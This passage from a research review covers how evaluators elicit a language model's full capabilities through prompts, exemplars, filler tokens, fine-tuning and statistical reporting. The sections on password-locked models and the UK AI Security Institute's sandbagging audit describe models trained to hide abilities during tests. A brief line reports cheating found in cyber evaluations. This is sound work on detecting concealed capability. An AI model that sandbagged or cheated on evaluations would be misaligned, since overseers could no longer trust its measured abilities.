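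Exemplars can even hurt models trained to reason at length. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave five open reasoning models exemplars with long solutions. On AIME 2025, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three lowered it by up to 35 per cent. Two of the models had learned from R1's reasoning, which has the same style as the exemplars, so an unfamiliar style does not explain their losses. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) suggests a possible cause is that exemplars can limit how long a model reasons on hard problems. However, that report covers base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and longer exemplars generally helped them on the easier MATH-500 problems.

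Some recent models still gain a great deal from exemplars on less familiar tasks. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested models on questions about clock and calendar time. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, rose from 12.0 per cent with no exemplars to 36.8 per cent with two and 41.4 per cent with eight. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did best with two exemplars, at 76.6 per cent, and fell to 65.8 per cent with eight. Better formatting probably accounted for part of the improvement, but in several settings many correctly formatted answers were still wrong.

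### Corrupting one step of the model's own reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered a model's written reasoning rather than the examples in its prompt. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The change might turn a 2 into a 7, or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The model could then ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

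They mainly tested Gemma-2-9B, on GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard, and repeated the experiment on two other models. One of these, R1-Distill-7B, is a small reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table shows each model's original accuracy in per cent, followed by the percentage of altered chains that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
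| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5; 3.9 | 74.8; 22.3 | 57.9; 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3; 12.4 | 40.8; 62.8 | 40.1; 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 38.5; 5.1 | 52.4; 2.7 | 20.2; 16.8 |

Gemma followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for it. Llama did too, and on each dataset it had lower original accuracy than Gemma and followed more errors. R1-Distill-7B recovered from most errors, and its results were less closely related to its accuracy. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training, which encourages a model to check its work, and to their use of only its longer chains.

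Jia and Mu altered numbers on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two datasets, so differences between the datasets could come from the type of error. They therefore ran the missing combinations too, using multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task. Altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 per cent on the harder arithmetic. False statements did so in 6.5 and 18.6 per cent of cases. In a regression on all the Gemma data, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8 per cent.

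The experiment isolates difficulty less cleanly than that split implies. The regression ranked four groups of tasks from easy to hard, so it counts any other difference between the groups as difficulty. On the harder arithmetic, the type of error also made a difference of 46 points. MMLU gives better evidence, because its 29 subjects shared one question format and received the same types of error. Errors reached the answer in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts.

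Two people also checked a sample of the outputs by hand. In a random subset of that sample, they judged that errors had carried through in 24 per cent of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44 per cent under the automatic labels. Most of the difference came from correct answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. The hand-checked rates were 15 per cent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the order of the datasets was unchanged, but the gap was smaller.

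Another limit is that Jia and Mu tested only questions that the model had first answered correctly. On a hard multiple-choice subject, more of those answers are lucky guesses, which almost any disturbance could change to wrong answers. Part of the trend could therefore appear even if the model paid little attention to its written steps. Luck does not explain the whole trend, because continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted words than those that ignored the error. The experiment also cannot show what written steps do on questions that a model gets wrong. All three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

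Jia and Mu call the chain "decorative" on easy tasks, which goes further than their result supports. Gemma could ignore a wrong number in a school maths problem because it could still read the question and rewrite the remaining steps. Recovering from one error doesn't show that it could have answered without writing any steps.

### Taking the whole chain away

He and colleagues, who proved limits on what a model can compute in a fixed number of passes, also tested how much open reasoning models depend on their written reasoning. They let each model finish its chain, replaced the chain with filler text unrelated to the problem, and made the model answer. On MATH-500, the accuracy of four models fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 per cent. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, kept the most accuracy on MATH-500 but lost 82 points on AIME 2024.

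They also gave Qwen3-32B only the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain, and it solved 13, 33 and 60 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems. The part it was given already contained the correct answer in 16, 38 and 68 per cent of cases, so the model rarely solved a problem unless the answer was already there. Putting the sentences in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because one sentence still stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain.

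These models had learned to reason at length before answering, and nothing in that training resembled having to answer right after a page of filler. Some of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar situation, and a model trained to answer directly might lose less.

### Filler that raises scores

Filler can also be added to a prompt that asks for a direct answer, which gives the model more tokens to process before it answers, without any written reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. This agrees with the results from the rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 and from the asterisks in the cipher experiments. Several newer models, however, do better with filler.

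Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt had ten solved examples with no reasoning. One version put the numbers from 1 to 100 between each question and its answer.

| Model | Score without filler (%) | Change with filler (points) |
|---|---|---|
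| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | +30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 |
| Seven others | 11.0 to 23.4 | −2.9 to +3.0 |

The models in the middle gained most even when measured in log-odds, so the limits of the scale do not explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash and the two Claude 4.5 models gained 0.4 to 0.5, while the seven weakest models changed by between −0.2 and +0.2. The figure for Opus 4.6 is less reliable because its interface did not let the researchers insert the filler into its reply.

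Models with middling scores did not always gain from filler. On four-digit multiplication, Opus 4.5 rose 10.0 points from 71.8 per cent, but Qwen3-235B started at 69.6 per cent and did not improve, and GLM-5 lost 3.0 points from 42.2 per cent. The kind of filler also mattered. Lists of animals or colours lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90 per cent to nearly zero, because the model stopped giving short answers. Baherwani and colleagues also found that one gain on multiplication remained when they prevented the filler from drawing on the question, so in that case the filler could not have been helping the model work on the problem.

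*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports large gains from low starting scores. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36. The gain was much smaller on questions that required adding two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, where DeepSeek V3 rose from 21 to 24 per cent. The researchers then examined the model's internal state at each filler dot and found the two recalled numbers. When the answer was wrong, the numbers were usually still present but their sum was missing, so the model had used the extra tokens to recall the facts but had not added them.

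In a further test, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal state at the dots from one question to another that added the same number to a different fact. The model gave the first question's answer to the second in 13 per cent of cases, so the dots carried information that the model used.

On multiple-choice questions, *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points from filler, with mostly smaller gains for more capable models. The two arithmetic studies do not show such a simple relation between gains and capability, so how filler helps probably depends on the task.

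Repeating the question is another way to add tokens without adding information. A model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it processes the start of a question without the end. In a second copy, every word comes after the complete question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none when models answered without reasoning. With reasoning switched on, repetition made little difference, possibly because reasoning models often restate parts of the question in their reasoning. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no effect on three collections of factual questions, so the benefit may depend on the task or the model.

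## Models whose hidden abilities are known in advance

A prompt that raises a model's score from 10 to 40 per cent shows that the model can reach 40, but not how much ability the prompt missed, because nobody knows an ordinary model's full ability. A score that stays at zero is even harder to interpret. Some researchers avoid the problem by building models with a known ability and deliberately suppressing it. They can then measure how much of the ability each recovery method restores.

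Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers a representative set of problems well. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning one that does not supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate single French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not.

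### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the known maximum. If such a model scores 10 per cent without the password and 40 with it, a method that reaches 25 without the password has recovered half of the hidden ability.

They mainly tried fine-tuning on demonstrations. These are solved problems, like exemplars, but the model trains on them instead of reading them in its prompt. The capable models had about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 wrote the good demonstrations for coding and maths. They also tried reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can write good answers but a program can check them.

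| Task | Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A few recovered nearly everything | Recovered most of the ability |
| MATH competition problems | A few recovered nearly everything | Did much worse when the weak model was very poor at maths |
| Explaining the bug in a program | A few helped, but scores stopped well below the maximum | Recovered most of the ability |
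| MMLU multiple-choice questions | Needed a few hundred to recover most of it | – |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues think MMLU needed more demonstrations because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. On the bug explanations, the models could not imitate the reference answers closely. When the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, scores nearly reached the maximum.

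Poor demonstrations recovered less of the models' hidden ability, however many the researchers used. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their own maximum. Developers sometimes test a new model by fine-tuning it on an earlier model's answers, as Anthropic did with Claude 3. This result suggests that such tests can underestimate the new model.

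The recovery also extended beyond the problems in the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics fully unlocked the others. On MMLU, fine-tuning on one subject mostly unlocked the others, though less evenly. The recovery extended across subjects even when each had its own password.

Reinforcement learning depended on the locked model sometimes getting an answer right by itself. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. If 1 per cent of its answers are correct, each round yields about six to learn from, but at 0.01 per cent all 50 rounds together yield about three. When the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, there was almost nothing to reinforce. An earlier blog post by Roger, *Password-locked models* (2023), describes a similar failure on a simpler task. Small models had learned to leave out the later numbers when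 adding seven to ten digits without the password. Reinforcement learning barely raised their scores in any of four runs, though Roger thought more training time and expertise might have worked.

### What prompts recovered

Most users cannot fine-tune a model, and the exemplar experiments in earlier sections changed only the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues give limited evidence about prompts. Their MMLU prompt always included one correctly solved question, yet the locked model still learned to answer poorly. They conclude that exemplars sometimes fail where fine-tuning on a small number of examples would work. They also warn that they made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts, so their models are a poor test of prompting methods.

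*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting with fine-tuning on password-locked models and on a second kind of model whose suppression is harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked for the second kind. Combining methods tended to help, and the paper recommends that evaluators fine-tune where they can.

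Prompts did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team built five models, some with suppressed abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones had them. The second team tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. One model with suppressed abilities gained less from these prompts than two ordinary models did. Different ordinary models also improved with different prompts, some unrelated to the task. Whether a model improved with a new prompt was therefore a poor indicator of whether it had been hiding an ability.

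Exemplars worked much better on models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that five exemplars, or just rewording the question, could raise accuracy on the supposedly removed material more than ten-fold. Such an increase is possible only if accuracy starts below 10 per cent, well under the 25 per cent expected from guessing on the four-option questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge they used. The unlearned models were probably not answering in the expected form, so the exemplars may have restored the format as well as the knowledge.

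### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities well, but it can also teach a model something new. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one correct solution from a stronger model. This restored full performance on every task where a model had been underperforming, but it also raised some scores that nobody had suppressed. An ordinary model gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, the test of specialist science. Most models reached nearly 100 per cent at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. That gain is almost no evidence of whether the model could play the game beforehand.

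Training raised one suppressed model's score on computer-security puzzles by about 35 points, although giving it the password raised the score by only 13. The rest of the gain may be new skill, or ability that the password did not bring out. Part of it may also be luck, since the team trained for many rounds and kept the version that improved most on the test.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test in which retraining could not teach the model the answers it was tested on. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event does not help date another, so any improvement on the 157 must come from information still stored in the model.

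The retrained models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scored 75 per cent on four-option questions and the retrained one scored 66, the ratio would be 88 per cent, but the model would have regained only 82 per cent of its lead over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. The method suits separate facts better than skills like decoding, because practice on one cipher text helps with the next.

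Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define the difference by what a model can produce within a practical budget of attempts. Training reveals an ability if it makes answers more common that the model could already reach, and creates one if it brings new answers within reach. Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original version. If p is the original probability of an answer, q its probability after training and R its reward, then for two answers a and b

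ln(q(a)/q(b)) = ln(p(a)/p(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose the right answer a is a thousand times less likely than a common wrong answer b. The first term on the right is then −6.9, and the right answer becomes the more likely one as soon as the reward term passes 6.9. A test score could jump at that point even though the training only reweighted answers that the model could already give. If the model never produces the right answer in any realistic number of attempts, there is nothing to reweight, as with the locked models that imitated random tokens.

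Li and Liu's practical test is to sample many answers from the original model. An answer that appears once in a hundred attempts was already within reach. Some answers need a long series of individually unlikely steps, and Li and Liu argue that training rarely produces these without search, feedback on the steps or outside tools. Asking a model to write out its reasoning arguably does something similar without any training, since it changes how the model arrives at an answer. Li and Liu ran no experiments, and their boundary between old and new abilities depends on the number of attempts, so an ability that counts as new after ten attempts may count as old after ten thousand.

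### Counting the information that training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model had to learn. A model that already has a skill should need very little information to start using it, while a model without the skill should need a lot. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), takes four steps:

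1. Before the model trains on an example, record how badly it predicts the answer. If it gives the right answer probability p, the cost is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits and a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit.
2. Train on that example, move to the next one and add up the costs over all n examples.
3. When training is finished, measure the average cost L of an answer on new test problems.
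4. Subtract n × L from the total.

The total in step 2 is the length of the message needed to send all the answers to someone who has the same model and trains it in the same way. The subtraction removes the part that the trained model still cannot predict, leaving the information that the model absorbed from the examples and can use on new problems.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.5 bits. One already has the skill and only has to identify the task, while the other has to learn the skill.

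| | Skill present | Skill absent |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | 40 |
| Cost per answer during training | 2 bits for the first, then 0.5 each | 2 bits each for the first 20, then 1 each |
| Total cost | 3.5 bits | 60 bits |
| n × L | 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits | 40 × 0.5 = 20 bits |
| EDL | 1.5 bits | 40 bits |

The two models scored the same before training and the same after it, but one absorbed about 27 times as much information. The information absorbed per example also changes differently as the training set grows. If the model with the skill trained on eight examples instead of four, its EDL would still be 1.5 bits, so the amount per example would halve. The other model would still be guessing after 10 examples and would have absorbed nothing, but after 20 it would have absorbed 1 bit per example. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in information per example as a sign that training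 revealed an existing ability, and an early rise as a sign that it taught a new one.

They also consider cases that could mislead. If the training answers are random, the model may memorise them, but it will predict new answers no better, and EDL will stay near zero. Learning the answer format uses information early in training and can look like the start of a new skill, so they recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

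EDL has limits as a test. It depends on the training method, so the same model and data can give different values at different learning rates. A single run on a few examples gives only a noisy estimate. EDL can be negative if the model trains for so long that it gets worse on new problems. It covers only training on solved examples, not prompts or reinforcement learning.

Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Information per token fell steadily when the model already had the ability and rose at first when it did not. In the most convincing experiment, they taught a model to multiply in one notation before measuring how it learned a related task. The earlier training cut the information needed for that task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers controlled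 whether the model had the skill, as with password-locked models, the result does not depend on guessing what it already knew. *Bits That Count* (2026), which uses the same measure, also covers reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and reports that a few bits from one example can often unlock a large share of a model's best performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A hundred 32-bit parameters hold at most 400 bytes, far too little to store a skill like algebra, so the models must already have had most of what they needed.

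### How a locked model differs from a badly prompted one

A password-locked model has practised the right answers during training and needs only the password to produce them. An ordinary model that fails at a task may never have practised it in that form. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore expect fine-tuning to need more demonstrations for ordinary failures than for their locked models, and they consider their results weaker evidence about accidental failures than about deliberate ones.

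The weak behaviour of the locked models may also have made reinforcement learning easier. The weak model had trained on the strong model's answers, which gave the locked model some partly good attempts to build on. In a toy task that involved applying a series of simple functions, models that learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that the researchers locked after ordinary training. The ease of recovery therefore depends partly on how the model acquired the lock.

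With prompts, the difference may be reversed, with ordinary models improving more than password-locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to stay weak when given no password or any of dozens of wrong ones, so most changes of wording should have no effect. Ordinary models have no such training and may respond well to a better prompt. Taylor and colleagues place their locked models between poorly prompted ordinary models and models that deliberately hide what they can do. They built both of these locked models from one Llama model, so others may behave differently.

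Password-locked models also leave out one common reason for failure, which is that a model may need to write out intermediate steps. When GPT-4 had to write out each letter to decode a shift cipher, the steps gave it another way to reach the answer rather than triggering a complete skill it already had. A password-locked model has the whole skill in the form the test requires, so it can represent a model that does not recognise the task but not one that needs those steps.

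### Two ways to score zero

When solved examples leave a score at zero, the model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but the examples don't trigger it. The locked models show that the second case is possible, since their scores stayed low with a correct exemplar in the prompt and rose after fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1's near-zero score on the SwapPairs cipher, before the prompt stated the rule, was a similar case. GPT-4o's zero on the Bacon cipher is harder to classify. Its near-random partial-credit score suggests a missing skill, but a locked model that imitated a poor enough model would score the same.

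Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few decoded Bacon texts and testing it on new ones could help show whether it already had the skill or learned it from the training. A large improvement after one to four texts would suggest that it already had most of the skill, and a slow rise over hundreds would suggest that the training was teaching it. Answer length matters here because a decoded sentence is long enough for one demonstration to carry a lot of information. On multiple-choice questions, even the locked models, which certainly had the ability, needed hundreds of examples to show most of it.

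## Measuring capability when each prompt gives a different score

Ordinary models have no password that brings out their full ability, so evaluators can report only how well a model did with the best method they tried within a given budget. This is a narrower measure than "the model's ability".

### The best score within a stated budget

This gives a working definition:

measured capability = the maximum of A(m, B) over all methods m in a set M

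M is the set of prompting methods, and B is the budget of tokens, attempts and tools. A(m, B) is the share of problems of a given kind that the model would solve using method m from M within budget B. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) uses a similar quantity, which also depends on what information the model sees and what software runs it. The paper treats the measured rate as an estimate for the configuration tested, not as a property of the model.

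For text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, the best of the four basic prompts scored 48.7 per cent, so that was the model's measured capability over those four methods. An evaluator who tried only zero-shot direct answering would have reported 10.4 per cent. Trying a fifth method could raise the maximum but not lower it, so the score from any single method is a lower bound on what the model can do with a wider choice of methods.

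The bound can fail if a model scores above its true rate by luck, or if it saw the test items in training, since its score is then weak evidence of how well it solves new problems. It can also fail if the model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The maximum is the highest score any one method gets on the whole test, not a score built from the best answer to each problem. On four-option questions, a model that guesses scores 25 per cent on average with one attempt per question, but 94 per cent with ten attempts if any correct one counts. Both figures can be called "accuracy", so a report has to state how it counts attempts.

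METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that a raw score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it. If extra spending raises the score a lot, the measure has to include how much was spent.

### Why one prompt distorts comparisons

Comparing models with a single prompt can be misleading because the prompt may understate some models' scores more than others. Even when a better prompt helps every model equally in log-odds, it raises middling scores most. For example, if three generations of a model score 5, 50 and 95 per cent with a plain prompt, and a better prompt adds one unit of log-odds to each, the second generation gains the most percentage points.

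| Generation | Plain prompt (%) | Better prompt (%) | Understatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Middle | 50 | 73 | 23 |
| Newest | 95 | 98 | 3 |

With the plain prompt, the score rises by 45 points per generation, so progress looks steady. With the better prompt, it rises by 61 points and then by 25, so progress seems to slow down. In practice, prompts help less evenly than in this example. Testing with a single prompt may also rank two models wrongly. On CipherBank, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 overtook Claude once the prompt stated the rules.

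Token budgets have distorted a real trend in this way. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons on cybersecurity puzzles. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The strongest models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the horizon grew about 60 per cent faster at the larger budget, which shortens its doubling time by more than a third.

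McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found a similar pattern on a wider set of tests. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added data from two cybersecurity tests. Their token budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual size. At large budgets, newer models generally scored higher, solving harder tasks more reliably. Part of this may come from the scale, since a newer model is more likely to half succeed at the long tasks that a small budget cuts off.

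Besides changing the budget, the researchers let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, in one condition, told them whether each answer was right. Those scores apply to work with a reliable checker, such as code with tests. Decoding a cipher has a partial checker, because a wrong key usually produces gibberish.

### What a score of zero rules out

Suppose a model decodes none of 501 texts, the number that Maskey and colleagues used for each cipher. If its true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be

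(1 − p)⁵⁰¹

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.6 per cent, so an evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.6 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives approximately this bound.

A success rate of 0.6 per cent can still matter. If it applied equally to every text, someone who tried one text 500 times would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting it right at least once, and would probably recognise the readable version.

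A model with substantial skill can also score this low under exact match. If it decodes each letter with 95 per cent accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets a 100-letter text fully right 0.6 per cent of the time. It would score zero on 501 such texts about one time in 20. A score that stays at zero is therefore weak evidence that solved examples did nothing, unless partial credit also stayed at the level of random text.

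The limit of 0.6 per cent also applies only to the prompt and budget that produced the zero. One of AISI's cybersecurity tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Tools and prompts can matter as much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cites CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first scored only 5 per cent at exploiting one common kind of software flaw. Google DeepMind researchers report that others later raised scores on the benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving models tools and letting them reason in steps. A twentyfold increase from 5 per cent would be a perfect score. The 2024 paper concludes that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on capability, because there is no principled way to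 tell whether the best method has been found.

This conclusion is logically correct, but it doesn't mean all zeros are equally informative. A zero on a cipher after one prompt is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The evidence is much stronger if the model still scores zero after twenty methods, a large budget, fine-tuning and tests of each sub-skill, although a twenty-first method might still work.

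### Retesting the winning prompt

Trying many prompts fixes one error and introduces another. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and a model solves 50 per cent of problems with each. On 100 items, luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

The highest of ten independent scores lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt averages at most about 58 per cent. If all ten prompts run on the same 100 items, the same easy items help every prompt, so the scores move together and the best one exceeds 50 per cent by less.

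The extra 8 points disappear when the evaluator runs the winning prompt on 100 fresh items, where it averages 50. Without this retest, an evaluator who tries ten prompts on a new model and one on an old model could report an 8-point improvement even if the two models are equally able. Using more items also helps, since with 1,000 items the best of ten prompts averages about 52.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls tuning prompts on the same items used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It is a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for testing AI. The guide suggests setting aside 2 to 5 items for exploration, using 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, and recording every setting tried.

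On a small benchmark, those shares leave too few items for a precise final score. With 100 items, the final set would have 20 to 30, and a score near 50 per cent would have a standard error of 9 to 11 points, which is larger than the bias the split removes. The guide says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. An evaluator with few items would do better to try fewer prompts and keep more items for the final test.

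### A procedure for testing and reporting

The results in earlier sections suggest the following steps for a test of whether a model can do something.

1. Decide which tools, how many tokens and how many attempts the question allows, and write this down before testing.
2. Separate the tuning items from the final ones.
3. Run direct answering, a request for written steps, and exemplars with and without steps. For a reasoning model, run several effort levels. Keep the direct-answer run even if steps seem certain to help, because they lowered GPT-4o's score on artificial grammars by 23 points.
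4. Match the exemplars to the item type. An exemplar for a Vigenère text should be a Vigenère text of similar length, with the answer in the required form, and should come from outside the final set.
5. Raise the output limit until almost no answers run into it, and report how many still do.
6. If the question allows tools, run the model with and without them and report the two scores separately.
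7. Report partial credit beside exact match, and score random text to find the lowest value that partial credit can realistically take.
8. Report results by difficulty for that model, using one batch of answers to sort the problems and a fresh batch to measure them.
9. Where scores stay near zero, test the sub-skills one by one.

Small formatting choices also belong in step 3. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, cites a 2023 finding that prompt format alone shifted the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 points.

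Step 5 does not justify using the longest output available. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two reasoning models of 32 billion parameters on 60 competition maths problems, using 32 different token budgets from 500 to 16,000. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. The exact peak is uncertain, because the highest of 32 scores on 60 problems is partly luck, but a fall at high budgets is a good reason to test several budgets.

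The sub-skill tests distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that can but did not. For example, a model that scores zero on whole texts in the Bacon cipher might be tested on single groups of five letters.

| Result of the sub-skill test | Likely reason for the zero |
|---|---|
| The model decodes whole texts once the prompt names the cipher | It did not recognise the cipher |
| It decodes single groups of five but loses its place in a long string | It has the code but cannot keep track; spaces between groups or a short program may fix this |
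| It decodes single groups only when the prompt lists the code for each letter | It lacks the code itself |
| It fails on single groups even with the list | It lacks a basic step, at least with the methods tried |

A useful report might read: "The model scored 12 per cent with a plain question. The best of eight methods scored 41 per cent on 300 tuning items and 38 per cent, plus or minus 8, on 150 fresh items. Answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and 2 per cent reached the limit. The model had no tools." A reader can then see how much the prompt mattered and estimate how much of the best score was luck.

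Published research seldom reports this much. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the full texts that covered reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent reported whether reasoning was on or off. An estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor also give an illustrative calculation in which nine settings that each keep 95 per cent of a model's performance would together keep only 63 per cent, if their effects were independent.

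### How much prompts and tools are worth

Evaluators put effort into elicitation partly because cheap methods can substitute for expensive training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed these methods, which they call post-training enhancements, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They group them into five types: tools, prompts, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

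Accuracy gains on different tests are hard to compare, so "AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" expresses each gain as an equivalent increase in training computation. This compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train a model and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the enhancement. On GSM8K, PaLM with 62 billion parameters and a chain-of-thought prompt beat PaLM with 540 billion parameters and an ordinary prompt. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the prompt was equivalent to at least 540/62, or about 9, times the training computation.

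| Method | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought exemplars | GSM8K | About 9 | Up to 10 times |
| Chain-of-thought exemplars | Joining last letters | More than 67 | Up to 10 times |
| Exemplars without steps | SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Exemplars without steps | Two question-answering sets | About 2 | 5 to 50 times |

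Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training computation would, and fine-tuning for them typically cost under 1 per cent of the original training. They based these estimates on other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. They found smaller gains from chain of thought with newer models.

The measure has weaknesses that matter for low scores. If a larger model barely improves on a test, even a small gain from a prompt converts into a huge amount of computation. Davidson and colleagues say the measure has no meaningful value when a bare model cannot do the task at all. The measure still shows why a developer needs a margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, where a developer introduces protections at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous.

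### When evaluators stop

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define elicitation as finding the score a model is likely to reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. One reason they give is that someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Another is that a technique discovered after release can make a model more dangerous than its tests suggested. Active elicitation also helps to check that nobody has adjusted the model to fail the tests.

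They admit that this gives no stopping point, because "there will always be some way of improving the model's capability at the task". An evaluator could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but they think that is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave the right amount of effort as an open question.

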